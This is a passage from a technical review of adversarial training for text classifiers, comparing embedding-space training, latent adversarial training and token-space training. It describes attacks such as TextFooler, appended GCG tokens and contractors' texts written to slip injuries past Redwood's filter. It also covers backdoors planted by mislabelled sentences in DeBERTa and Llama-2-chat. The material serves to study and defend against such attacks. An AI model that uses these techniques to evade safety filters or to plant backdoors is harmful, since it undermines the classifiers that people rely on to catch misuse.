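| Training | IMDB (%) | IMDB to Yelp (%) | MR (%) | MR to Yelp (%) | Minutes to train on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49 | 91.24 | 85.27 | 87.06 | 79 |
| Back-translation | 93.44 | 91.50 | 84.96 | 87.77 | 211 |
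| A2T texts | 92.59 | 89.97 | 83.58 | 83.62 | 1,601 |
| BERT-Attack texts | 92.63 | 90.04 | 84.61 | 80.41 | 1,495 |
| Embeddings, LDS | 93.24 | 92.09 | 86.49 | 81.80 | 163 |
| Embeddings, PGD | 93.80 | 92.11 | 86.59 | 88.16 | 158 |

The PGD version is best in every accuracy column and takes twice as long as ordinary training, while the token-space methods take about twenty times as long. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that attack programs sometimes change a text's meaning but keep its label, so the classifier trains on wrong labels. That would explain why training on A2T and BERT-Attack texts lowered accuracy, while training on back-translated texts hardly did.

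To find out why shifted embeddings helped, they fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech and looked for neurons that respond to one part of speech. Across the eight categories they list, about 46 percent of the words that most strongly activated the chosen neurons belonged to the right category after ordinary training, and about 66 percent after PGD training. But the share rose from 13 to 60 percent for adjectives and fell from 100 to zero for past-tense verbs. More specialised neurons may accompany better generalisation, but the experiment does not show that they cause it.

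### A larger search region

A year earlier, another comparison had ranked embedding-space training first. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021; not the group behind the 2016 gradient penalty) tested eleven defences on BERT, using AG News articles and IMDB reviews. One of the eleven was FreeLB++, their own variant of *FreeLB*.

FreeLB++ leaves out the part of PGD that brings the shift back within the budget. Each step has a fixed length $\alpha$, so after $t$ steps the shift satisfies

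$$\|\delta_t\|\le t\,\alpha,$$

and the number of steps now decides how far the adversary can go. Li and colleagues used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB, compared with the two or three that were usual for *FreeLB*.

They also limited the attacks, because unrestricted attacks sometimes replace every word in a text. An attack could choose among at most 50 substitutes per word and had to keep a similarity score of at least 0.84 with the original. It could change at most 30 percent of the words in a news article and 10 percent in a film review, and could query the classifier at most 50 times per word of text. The table gives, in percent, accuracy under attack on 1,000 texts per collection and clean accuracy on the whole test set.

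| Defence | AG News, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| Training on attacked texts | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| PGD on embeddings | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
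| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

SAFER and RanMASK classify many copies of a text and average the results. SAFER's copies contain random synonyms, and RanMASK's contain random gaps. FreeLB++ beat every other defence in five of the six pairings of attack and dataset, without losing accuracy on clean text. The exception was BERT-Attack on AG News, where six other defences, including plain *FreeLB*, did better.

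Some rival defences train on lists of synonyms, and they do much better if the attacker uses the same list. With a shared list, SAFER's accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack rises from 31.8 to 46.6 percent. FreeLB++, which trains in embedding space and needs no list, is still more accurate at 51.5 percent.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of steps. The clean accuracy of FreeLB++ peaked at 5 steps and its accuracy under attack peaked at 30, and each declined after its peak. A developer who tunes embedding-space training only for clean accuracy, as its inventors did, will therefore probably choose a setting that sacrifices much of the available robustness.

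### What could reconcile the two comparisons

The most likely explanation is the budget. On AG News, Li and colleagues ran PGD training with several budgets and tested the classifiers with TextFooler. Accuracy under attack was 21.8 percent with a budget of 0.01, barely above the 19.1 percent of an undefended classifier, but it rose to 43.6 percent with a budget of 0.1 and 45.2 percent with a budget of 1. Altinisik and colleagues used 0.003. If both groups' budgets limit the total length of the shift across all words, Altinisik's adversary was too weak to make the network much more robust to real word swaps. If 0.003 is the limit for each word, the total for a 208-word review is still only about 0.04. However, Altinisik and colleagues also describe clipping the shift to within ±ε. If that limit applies to each number in the shift, the total could exceed 1 and the explanation fails.

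The number of steps also differs, at three versus 10 or 30. FreeLB++ doesn't separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the budget, since taking more steps both makes the search more thorough and allows larger perturbations.

Limits on the attacker can matter little when the classifier is undefended. On IMDB, the restricted TextFooler of Li and colleagues flipped 88.8 percent of the correctly classified reviews. Altinisik and colleagues report 80.6 percent of all samples, which would be about 86 percent of the correctly classified ones. But limits can make a defended classifier look more robust than it is, because an attack that now needs more edits may reach its limit before it succeeds. Tamber and colleagues found a large effect of this kind after training a search model to resist small edits such as swapped letters. With a small search budget, attacks succeeded 72 percent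 of the time against the ordinary model and 9 percent against the trained one. With a larger budget, the figures were almost 100 and 78 percent.

Tuning also favoured FreeLB++, because Li and colleagues chose its settings on held-out texts with robustness in mind but took the other defences' settings from the original papers. Altinisik and colleagues say improved versions of their two embedding methods should do better, and their results are best read as lower bounds.

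All this explains why training might not improve robustness, but it explains less well why training would reduce it. In the 2021 study, even ordinary PGD training cut TextFooler's success rate on IMDB from 88.8 to 72.3 percent, whereas in the 2022 study the success rate rose from 80.6 to 94.7 percent. Training with a tiny perturbation budget should leave a classifier about as vulnerable as before, and I know of no experiment that changes these differences one at a time to find out what made the classifier more vulnerable.

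### Transfer between kinds of attack

In February 2026 Tamber and colleagues asked whether training against one kind of change protects against others. They studied three kinds of model that score text: a retriever that finds passages for a search query, a reranker that puts the passages in order, and a reward model that grades chatbot answers. An attack succeeds if, for example, an irrelevant passage ranks first, so success can be clearly tested without anyone judging what counts as harmful.

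Their embedding-space training took a single gradient step from a random starting shift. They attacked the models by searching through up to 512 rounds of edits. Three attacks change the text: crude edits to letters and words, token swaps guided by the gradient, and swaps that a language model proposes to fit the context. Two others insert an unrelated sentence or the search query. Each table cell gives the values before and after medium-strength embedding-space training.

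| Attack | Measure | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude edits | Average rounds needed | 62.7 → 80.2 | 122 → 168 | 97.9 → 148 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | Average rounds needed | 16.2 → 17.4 | 61.8 → 76.2 | 93.8 → 123 |
| Swaps that fit the context | Average rounds needed | 33.9 → 36.2 | 87.6 → 90.9 | 48.6 → 65.8 |
| Inserted sentence | ASR (%) | 31.2 → 28.2 | 21.1 → 20.1 | 2.33 → 1.99 |
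| Inserted query | ASR (%) | 4.31 → 3.99 | 3.08 → 3.29 | – |

Perturbing word embeddings during training slowed every editing attack, but at least 89 percent still succeeded within 512 rounds. It barely helped against inserted text, and a larger perturbation budget did not reliably help more. At the largest budget, the reranker's attack success rate for inserted queries rose to 4.86 percent. Training on texts with insertions cut the success rate for inserted sentences to 10.2 percent for the retriever, 0.20 percent for the reranker and 0.03 percent for the reward model.

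This failure fits the containment argument, since an inserted sentence adds positions that no shift can produce.

Embedding-space training again improved the average quality of search results, from 57.0 to 58.1 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.2 for the reranker, and left the reward model's accuracy unchanged at 63.3 percent. Combining embedding shifts, crude edits, gradient-guided swaps and insertions gave the broadest protection, and search models trained this way still ranked passages better than those trained without adversarial training.

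### A collapse during training

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, trained BERT and RoBERTa to detect toxic comments. They used Jigsaw, a collection of comments written by people, and ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups that a language model generated. Their attack shifts the embeddings by PGD and then replaces each shifted vector with a nearby real token. It reduced the undefended classifiers' accuracy on the altered texts to about zero.

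One of their defences was the fast gradient method, which takes a single step per text, as Miyato and colleagues did, with a budget of 1.0. On Jigsaw, BERT's accuracy on the attacked texts rose to 42.7 percent after three passes through the data, then fell to 10.9 percent after the fourth and 6.0 after the fifth. RoBERTa's fell from 69.0 percent after the first pass to 12.4 after the second. Neither model returned to its peak. There was no such drop on ToxiGen, where BERT stayed between 31 and 35 percent and RoBERTa rose from 22.9 to 38.7.

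Clean accuracy barely reflected the loss of robustness. While BERT's accuracy on the attacked Jigsaw texts fell from 42.7 to 6.0 percent, its clean accuracy fell from 95.0 to 94.0 percent and the training loss kept falling. Only 7.9 percent of the comments in that test set are toxic, so a classifier that labeled every comment harmless would score 92.1 percent.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga trace the collapse to a bottleneck. Each Jigsaw classifier relies heavily on one attention head (one of the 144 parallel units that carry out the attention step) to spot toxic comments. Switching off that head in RoBERTa restored 70.4 points of accuracy on attacked texts. They argue that because the gradient runs mostly through this head, training on gradient steps makes the network rely on it even more. ToxiGen classifiers use many heads to detect toxicity.

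The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by training with the head removed. A simpler possibility is that the network learned to make the single-step attack ineffective by changing the loss so that the gradient at the starting point no longer leads to the worst shift. Attacking the embeddings with many PGD steps, before and after the collapse, would help distinguish the two explanations.

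The attacked texts also appear to be a fixed set made against the undefended classifiers. If so, even the peaks show only that these attacks had stopped working, and a new search against the trained network could do more damage. The comparison between methods uses the best pass for each classifier, so the main results don't show the collapse.

Those results otherwise agree with Altinisik and colleagues. Single-step training gave the highest clean accuracy in all four pairings of network and collection. Adding attacked texts to the training data produced more robust classifiers in three of the four, but it lowered clean accuracy on Jigsaw by 6 to 11 points.

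### FreeLB on a larger language model

Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared their own defence with *FreeLB* as a baseline in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*. In June 2026 they tested FreeLB on Llama-3 with eight billion parameters, using three gradient steps and budgets between 0.15 and 0.6. The tasks were checking claims (FEVER) and answering questions that need several facts (HotpotQA), common sense (CSQA) or an understanding of social situations (SIQA). The attacks were TextFooler, TextBugger, the synonym attack PWWS, and typing errors.

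| Task | Clean accuracy, no defence (%) | With FreeLB | ASR, no defence (%) | With FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 51.76 | 76.33 | 75.50 | 42.71 |
| HotpotQA | 44.00 | 46.77 | 52.62 | 60.95 |
| CSQA | 68.14 | 74.11 | 63.12 | 77.89 |
| SIQA | 52.60 | 82.14 | 63.45 | 34.97 |

Perturbing word embeddings raised clean accuracy on all four tasks, but it lowered the attack success rate on two and raised it on the other two. The split was clearest on CSQA, where clean accuracy rose by 6 points and the attack success rate by 15. Abouzaid and colleagues attribute the uneven results to training that shifts embeddings smoothly while the attacks change whole tokens.

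These results should be read with some caution. The gains of 25 and 30 points in clean accuracy are far larger than those in any of the other studies, so the two models probably differ in more than the perturbation. The undefended model also scores higher on HotpotQA under attack (50.99 percent) than without an attack. ASR here is the share of attacked texts that the model gets wrong, so accuracy and ASR should add up to 100 for a model that always answers. They do for *FreeLB* on CSQA and SIQA, but they add up to 110 on FEVER.

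Their own defence picks one of three models for each text and can decline to answer. It cut the attack success rate to between 4 and 14 percent, largely by refusing 81 to 97 percent of the attacked texts. *FreeLB* cannot refuse a text, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well each method classifies altered text.

### From embeddings to hidden layers

LAT has the same problem with inserted text as perturbing word embeddings does, because shifting a hidden layer's activations can't add positions to the text either. Even if a developer perturbs the end of each text, they would still need to test separately whether the classifier works when a long insertion is made in the middle.

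Single-step training could fail the same way in a hidden layer, because the inner search is the same. Nobody has shown that LAT collapses as the Jigsaw classifiers did, but a developer who watches only the training loss and clean accuracy wouldn't notice a collapse. Measuring accuracy under a fresh attack after each pass can catch one, and it takes little compute compared with the training.

Li and colleagues found that a larger perturbation region helps, up to a point, which is a good reason to try a wide range of budgets in LAT. Their specific values don't carry over to other layers, where the vectors have a different scale.

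The gain in clean accuracy is less certain with latent adversarial training (LAT). Part of that gain seems to come from separating the embeddings of words like "good" and "bad", which embedding-space training does by shifting those embeddings directly. In LAT, the adversary perturbs a later layer, and the embeddings change only through the gradient passed back to them. LAT might improve the hidden states in a similar way, or it might reduce accuracy because the perturbation budget includes hidden states for which a different label would be correct.

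The poor results against TextFooler also don't count heavily against LAT. Wu and colleagues found when developing CreAT that perturbing embeddings can raise the loss on some tasks while barely changing the encoder's output. A perturbation applied at a hidden layer doesn't have to pass through the layers below it. The most relevant experiments train both kinds of classifier on the same data and attack them in the same way, as the 2024 and 2026 LAT studies did with their embedding-space baselines.

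Even then, a lower ASR can have causes other than the adversary in training, such as badly calibrated confidence scores that mislead the attack, or a simpler change to the hidden states. One of the three models in Abouzaid and colleagues' defence just removes the direction in which a text's token vectors vary most. It never refuses to answer and was not trained against an adversary, but its ASR was lower than *FreeLB*'s on all four tasks (on HotpotQA, for example, 25.6 percent against 61.0 percent).

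## The injury-classifier experiment on unforeseen attacks and backdoors

Casper and colleagues compared LAT directly with embedding-space adversarial training on a task for which people had already written thousands of attacks. They released the first version of the paper in March 2024 and published the final version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

In a 2024 talk, *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper named two aims: to narrow the gap between the failures developers find and those they don't foresee, and to estimate its size. The experiment therefore uses the attacks only for testing.

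### Redwood's injury classifier

The task and the texts come from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues there wanted to build a story generator that would never write that a character gets injured. The generator reads three sentences of a story and proposes a fourth, and a classifier rejects any sentence that introduces an injury. They chose injuries because ordinary readers can recognise them easily.

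The researchers fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a relative of BERT with 304 million parameters, on 166,210 labelled passages based on fan fiction, about 10 percent of which described injuries. They then attacked the classifier in three rounds and trained it on the results. Contractors wrote 1,492 training passages by hand, the language model GPT-3 produced 12,514 more by paraphrasing such passages, and contractors using a rewriting tool added 4,904.

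This was token-space adversarial training with people as the main adversary, and it made the classifier harder to fool. The average time contractors took to find a new adversarial example rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. One researcher, who didn't know which classifier each text had fooled, rated the injuries in the remaining failures as somewhat less blatant.

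The training made no visible difference on ordinary passages. A random sample of about 100,000 contained 2,447 injurious passages, and the original and final classifiers each missed two of them. The original classifier made so few errors that even a sample this large could hardly have revealed an improvement.

The Redwood team later conceded that it had fallen well short of its goal and that its first announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on random passages or eliminated blatant failures. In about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, one researcher produced a plainly violent passage that passed the filter because the final classifier put the probability of injury at 0.10 percent.

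The classifier had not even learned its training material well. With the threshold at 0.5, it labelled more than 99 percent of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites harmless, although most of them were injurious. The team thought the model was too small to learn much from about 6,000 adversarial examples. The team also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise signs of the contractors' texts, which would not make it more robust to anything else.

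That suspicion makes the dataset a good test for LAT. A classifier that has never trained on the contractors' texts can't have learned their telltale signs, so any improvement on those texts must have another cause.

### Eight planted mistakes

Casper and colleagues started with the same network, DeBERTa-v3-large, and the part of Redwood's data that contains no attacks. Like Ziegler's team, they counted passages that the contractors had marked "unsure" as injurious. They also dropped some passages to balance the two labels.

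Before testing any defence, the researchers planted eight backdoors. Each was a mislabelled text of one or two sentences, copied 250 times into the training data. Four describe injuries but are labelled "non-injurious", such as one beginning "They were all killed in the AI incident". The other four are labelled "injurious" although nobody is harmed, such as one beginning "Things went pretty well overall, and everyone turned out ok".

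The backdoor in this experiment only requires the classifier to memorise eight short texts, whereas a backdoor in a text classifier more often consists of a trigger word that changes the verdict on any text containing it. Removing the memorised backdoor means getting the classifier to judge those eight texts by their content again. Success doesn't show that the same training would remove a trigger that works across many texts.

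After this poisoned fine-tuning, they continued training on clean data in three ways:

- LAT, with the perturbation at layer 3 of 24;
- embedding-space adversarial training;
- random-perturbation training.

The first two methods used PGD to find the worst-case shifts. None of the methods used the planted texts or any altered text in this stage, so the defender knew neither the backdoors nor the attacks.

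Random-perturbation training also helps separate the effect of the adversary from the effect of further training, because a network that keeps training on clean data may forget the eight planted texts without any adversary. Random shifts in a space with so many dimensions barely change the loss, so this control should behave much like ordinary fine-tuning.

They ran each method with several perturbation budgets and saved copies of the network, called checkpoints, at several points during each run. For every checkpoint they measured ROC-AUC on ordinary held-out passages, on human-written adversarial texts from the Redwood project, and on the eight planted texts with their correct labels.

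### The Pareto frontier and the area under it

A larger budget may make a classifier more robust but less accurate on clean texts, so comparing methods at a single budget could favour whichever method is best suited to that budget. Casper's team instead plotted all the checkpoints, with performance on clean texts on one axis and robustness on the other.

One checkpoint dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier consists of the checkpoints that no other checkpoint dominates. A developer who cares only about these two measures would have no reason to choose a checkpoint outside the frontier.

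The following example uses invented scores, with ROC-AUC multiplied by 100.

| Checkpoint | Training | Clean texts | Attacked texts | On the joint frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | LAT | 95 | 70 | Yes |
| B | LAT | 93 | 78 | Yes |
| C | LAT | 90 | 80 | No, F dominates it |
| D | Embedding-space | 96 | 66 | Yes |
| E | Embedding-space | 92 | 76 | No, B dominates it |
| F | Embedding-space | 90 | 81 | Yes |

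Embedding-space training provides the checkpoint with the best clean score and the one with the best score under attack. LAT provides the two between them, at the "elbow" of the frontier, where a developer who cares about both measures would probably look.

The area under a method's own frontier summarizes such a plot in one number. The frontier is a staircase whose height at each clean score is the best score under attack among that method's checkpoints that do at least as well on clean texts. A larger area means that the method offers better combinations of the two scores overall.

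The percentage difference between two areas depends on where the axes start, even when the checkpoints are the same. If the axes start at 88 for clean texts and 60 for attacked ones, the areas in the example are 114 for LAT and 98 for embedding-space training, so LAT leads by 16 percent. If both axes start at zero, the areas are 7,574 and 7,706, and LAT is 1.7 percent behind.

### Results on text and images

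On the injury task, LAT improved on embedding-space training across much but not all of the frontier. The plots for the human-written attacks and the backdoors both resemble the invented example. The checkpoints at the elbow generally came from LAT, but some of the others on the frontier came from embedding-space or random-perturbation training. A developer willing to give up a lot of clean performance for robustness, or the reverse, might therefore have done better without LAT.

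The same team's image experiment gave a clearer result. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs and tested it on 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Every checkpoint on the frontier was trained with LAT, both for these attacks and for eight planted backdoors.

The baselines probably explain part of the difference between the image and text results. In the image experiment, LAT outperformed a method that perturbed pixels, but most of that method's checkpoints were less robust to the unseen attacks than the network had been before the training.

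The team also perturbed a different part of the image network, shifting activations near the output, after the residual blocks that do most of the processing. In the text classifier, LAT's perturbation comes only three layers, out of 24, after the one in embedding-space training. Both methods shift continuous vectors low in the text classifier, so they are unlikely to produce very different classifiers.

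LAT also had mixed results in text generation. It removed eight backdoors from the chatbot Llama-2-7B-chat better than embedding-space training did with one dataset, but worse with another. At some settings, LAT and the other two methods all entrenched the backdoors.

### Variation between runs

LAT's lead on text only matters if it is larger than the differences that chance produces. Fine-tuning the same network twice with the examples in a different order gives two slightly different classifiers. The main comparison used several runs per method, but with different budgets, so the spread among them reflects both budget and chance. The appendix comparison of layers averaged three runs per layer, which helps in choosing a layer but doesn't measure how much the area under a frontier would change if someone repeated the whole experiment.

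A frontier also favors methods whose scores vary more, because it keeps only the best checkpoints. Suppose two methods are equally good on average, but chance gives the first method's scores a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the second's a standard deviation of 1 point. If each has ten independent checkpoints at about the same clean score, the best one will on average be about 0.8 points above the mean for the first method and about 1.5 points above it for the second.

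If LAT's scores vary more than those of embedding-space training, part of its lead at the elbow could have arisen this way. The fairest check would be to repeat each method's full set of runs several times, compute the area each time, and see whether LAT's areas are consistently larger.

The choice of test passages adds more uncertainty. Redwood's test set of tool-assisted rewrites has 1,584 passages, of which 84 percent are injurious and only about 250 are harmless. On such a set, a ROC-AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.008, so a gap of 0.01 between two classifiers could easily come from the choice of passages. Testing both methods on the same passages cancels some of this error, because a passage that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

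The problem is more serious for the backdoors, where four injurious and four harmless texts make only 16 pairs for ROC-AUC. Ranking one more pair correctly raises the score by 0.0625, so a small average gain could come from a single pair at a few checkpoints.

One of the eight labels is also open to dispute. The sentence about a robot doctor who "skillfully healed you" counts as harmless in this test, but a patient who needs healing was presumably ill or hurt. Ziegler's team labeled some passages injurious when they only implied an earlier injury or death. The robot doctor sentence appears in four of the 16 pairs.

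### How the team chose layer 3

Embedding-space training always perturbs the embeddings, but LAT can be applied at many layers, so the team tried different ones and selected one that performed well overall. For the injury classifier, most early layers did relatively well and layer 3 did best.

This comparison used the same task as the main experiment and measured both clean ROC-AUC and robust ROC-AUC on the human-written attacks. The choice of layer therefore depended on the kind of text that the experiment treats as unforeseen. No attack text entered the training data, but a developer facing truly unknown attacks could not have chosen the layer this way.

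Choosing a layer by its test results tends to inflate the final score. New training runs at layer 3 would remove the part of its advantage that came from lucky runs, but not any part that came from layer 3 happening to suit these particular attack texts. To remove that too, the developer would have to choose the layer on one set of attacks and test it on another. Redwood could have done this with its data, for example by choosing the layer on the hand-written passages and testing it on the tool-assisted ones.

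LAT did well at most early layers, which counts in its favour because the result doesn't depend on one layer that happened to work. But selecting the layer may explain part of LAT's lead over embedding-space training, which involved no such selection.

Casper and colleagues emphasise that they selected the layer by hand, and report that in preliminary experiments LAT at the wrong layer could do worse than ordinary adversarial training. They consider this sensitivity to the layer the method's main drawback, and say that its better results require more tuning. The budget makes that tuning harder, because a given ε has no clear meaning at a hidden layer.

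They also list faster training among LAT's benefits. At layer 3 the saving is small, because each step of the search for the worst-case shift can skip only the first three of 24 layers, an eighth of the layers' computation. A developer who first has to compare several layers will use far more computation than this saves.

### What the comparison left out

None of the three methods trained on real altered texts. The team chose embedding-space training as the baseline to avoid searching for token changes or writing attacks by hand, and cited many earlier papers that used similar methods. The choice also kept the test fair in one respect, because the human-written attacks were equally new to every classifier.

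The experiment leaves open whether LAT would beat token-space training, the method Redwood had used on this task. The existing data would have allowed a direct comparison. One classifier could have been trained on the hand-written attacks and their paraphrases, another with LAT on the clean passages alone, and both could have been tested on the tool-assisted rewrites. Token-space training would have had an advantage, since the contractors' texts probably share features, but a developer would want to know how much of that advantage LAT can match without collecting any attacks.

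The attack texts were also fixed. Contractors had written them to fool Redwood's classifiers, which had the same architecture, and nobody searched for new weaknesses in the classifiers trained with LAT. Ziegler's team had found that such texts can make a defence look more robust than it is. The team's final classifier caught most of the rewrites that had fooled earlier versions, yet contractors with the tool could still find a new failure in 26 minutes. Timing the same kind of attack on the LAT classifiers would have measured their robustness more directly.

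ROC-AUC is a sensible metric for comparing methods, but it does not closely match Redwood's original goal. The finished filter used a single, very strict threshold. A better overall ranking of texts may not help the filter catch the few injurious passages that score lowest, which are the ones that get through.

Casper and colleagues say the most likely harm from their work is a false sense of security, if developers trust a model because it withstands changes to its hidden states. They recommend using several safeguards, both in the model and around it.

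For future work, they proposed adversaries that target a specific failure. Sheshadri and colleagues did this for chatbots with targeted LAT, but targeting would make no difference for the injury classifier because it has only two labels.

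## Language-model classifiers under attacks that append tokens

In July 2026, He and colleagues filled two gaps in the injury-classifier experiment. They compared LAT with both token-space and embedding-space adversarial training, and attacked every resulting classifier from scratch.

They built on Howe and colleagues, who had trained classifiers of many sizes on attacked texts. When attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker gained more at every size. Howe's team suggested that latent-space methods, which find perturbations with less computation, might shift the advantage toward the defender.

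### Models, tasks and attacks

He and colleagues put a two-label classification head on the last token of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Pythia-1.4B. They first fine-tuned each model in the ordinary way, with three passes over up to 20,000 texts per task.

Two of the tasks use natural text. IMDB contains film reviews, and EnronSpam contains emails that the classifier labels as spam or not. These texts have at least 100 tokens, and the classifier reads at most 512. The third task, PasswordMatch, uses pairs of passwords generated by a program. The classifier has to grant access if the user's password matches the system's and deny it otherwise, so "spinodal" and "distraught" should give "denied". These inputs are only 12 to 20 tokens long.

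GCG and the random attack both append ten tokens to each text. GCG runs for ten rounds. The random attack draws ten new tokens up to 500 times and stops as soon as the classifier mislabels the text. Each attack ran on 100 texts held out from the fine-tuning data. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of all 100 texts on which the attack succeeded.

### Training on attacked texts and on shifted embeddings

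The token-space alternative is R2D2, a method from work on chatbots that Howe and colleagues adapted for classifiers. In each round, GCG attacks 200 texts using the current classifier, and the results are added to a growing pool. The classifier then trains on a mixture of clean texts and attacked texts from the pool. The sampling favours attacked texts that are recent and still cause a high loss. The number of attack iterations increases over the rounds, because an attack with a fixed number would soon stop succeeding and give the classifier nothing new to learn from.

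In the experiments by Howe and colleagues, five rounds of this training cut the attack success rate on several tasks from above 90 percent to below 20. Further rounds brought it below 5 percent for classifiers of every size.

The competing method that perturbs embeddings is continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues developed for chatbots in 2024. For CAT, He and colleagues used ten PGD steps and a budget of 0.05.

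### Results on film reviews

| Model | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR, random tokens (%) | ASR, GCG (%) | Trillion operations per training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 98 | 93 | 97 | – |
| | R2D2 | 100 | 8 | 58 | 3,750 |
| | CAT | 98 | 1 | 8 | 185 |
| | LAT | 95 | 0 | 2 | 167 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Ordinary | 100 | 98 | 99 | – |
| | R2D2 | 96 | 7 | 35 | 331 |
| | CAT | 97 | 3 | 35 | 76 |
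| | LAT | 95 | 6 | 10 | 66 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Ordinary | 97 | 73 | 97 | – |
| | R2D2 | 100 | 5 | 19 | 162 |
| | CAT | 98 | 4 | 19 | 32 |
| | LAT | 96 | 1 | 14 | 29 |

On all three models, GCG succeeded least often after training with LAT, and all three defences were far better than none. This is much stronger evidence for LAT on text than the injury task gave. Training on shifted hidden states protected against real appended tokens, even though shifting the hidden states of an existing text cannot add the extra positions.

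Each figure is based on 100 texts, so some of the gaps are too small to mean much. On Pythia, 14 percent of texts fooled the LAT classifier and 19 percent fooled the CAT classifier, with standard errors of 3.5 and 3.9 points. If the samples are treated as independent, the 95 percent interval for the 5-point difference runs from about −5 to +15. Both classifiers faced the same texts, so a paired comparison could be more precise, but not enough to establish a difference. Even if every text that fooled the LAT classifier also fooled the CAT one, only five texts would separate them. If the classifiers were equally robust, all five would favor the same one by chance once in 16 times.

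LAT's lead over CAT on Llama, 2 percent against 8 percent, is borderline statistically significant. Its 25-point lead on Qwen is more than four standard errors, so the random choice of texts can't explain it. But each figure appears to come from a single training run, and differences between runs would add to the uncertainty.

LAT's clean accuracy was one to five points below that of ordinary training on each model, although embedding-space training often raises clean accuracy. CAT matched or beat ordinary training on two of the three models.

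### What the training costs

Per training text, LAT used about 1/22 of R2D2's computation on Llama, 1/5 on Qwen and somewhat less than 1/5 on Pythia. Nearly all of R2D2's computation goes into searching for attacked texts, because GCG runs the classifier on 128 candidates in every round of every attack.

These ratios depend on how one divides the search's computation among the training texts. He and colleagues divide it by the number of texts in R2D2's short training run. On Llama, that run had five rounds of 200 updates with four texts each, or 4,000 texts in all. At 3,750 trillion operations per text, it took about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations. LAT would use as many on about 90,000 texts, or four and a half passes through the 20,000 training texts. On Pythia, LAT would match R2D2's total in less than two passes. The paper doesn't give the length of the LAT runs, so LAT could save much less computation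 over a whole training run than the table suggests.

LAT and CAT need about the same amount of compute by this estimate. But when He and colleagues timed both with eight inner steps, CAT took a fifth longer per update than LAT on Pythia and a third longer on Qwen.

### Unequal conditions

LAT had several advantages over CAT besides the layer it perturbed. Its adversary shifted only the last 20 tokens, while CAT's could spread its budget over the whole text. That restriction is reasonable for a developer who expects suffix attacks, but CAT could have used it too.

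The LAT figures also come from the best combination of layer and budget in a sweep, whereas the paper describes a single setting for CAT. If nine settings all had a true attack success rate of 17 percent and each was measured independently on 100 texts, the lowest measured rate would average about 11 percent. This selection effect is weaker when the settings are measured on the same texts, because the results tend to be correlated, but it could still account for much of the gap on Pythia.

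LAT updated every weight in the network, while CAT updated less than 1 percent as many. CAT used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, and it stored the frozen weights at four-bit precision. The two methods therefore differ in more than where the perturbation enters, and these other differences may explain some of the gap between their results.

He and colleagues generated R2D2's training attacks from the same 100 texts on which they later measured robustness. This gave R2D2 a large advantage, because the classifier had trained on attacked versions of the test texts, and it makes LAT's lead on film reviews more impressive. But R2D2 was also handicapped, because it ran for only four to seven rounds and its training attacks had at most 29 iterations, compared with up to 64 in the original work. For Llama, the team also lowered the learning rate and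 halved the batch size to keep clean accuracy from collapsing. Attacks on Llama still succeeded 58 percent of the time after five rounds. Howe and colleagues got much better results on several tasks, even though they tested with a stronger attack. The Llama result probably reflects the short, cautious R2D2 run more than it reflects training on attacked texts in general.

The attack was weak for all the trained classifiers. Ten rounds are enough to break an undefended one, but Howe and colleagues used 128 against classifiers that had gone through adversarial training. They found that the success rate $\rho$ rises smoothly with the attacker's computation $\kappa$, roughly as

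$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\log_{10}\kappa+b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the classifier and the attack. Nobody has measured $a$ for a classifier trained with LAT. If it were 1, going from 10 to 128 rounds would multiply the odds of success by 12.8, and the 2 percent on Llama would become about 21 percent.

The team left out attacks that rewrite the whole text, reasoning that these give the attacker far more freedom than a suffix does. The results therefore don't show how the LAT classifiers would handle a paraphrase.

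### Spam and passwords

On the other two tasks, He and colleagues tested only Pythia-1.4B and left out CAT. Here R2D2 did better than LAT.

| Task | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR, random tokens (%) | ASR, GCG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnronSpam | Ordinary | 99 | 55 | 96 |
| | R2D2 | 100 | 3 | 11 |
| | LAT | 100 | 11 | 29 |
| PasswordMatch | Ordinary | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| | R2D2 | 100 | 0 | 4 |
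| | LAT | 100 | 51 | 88 |

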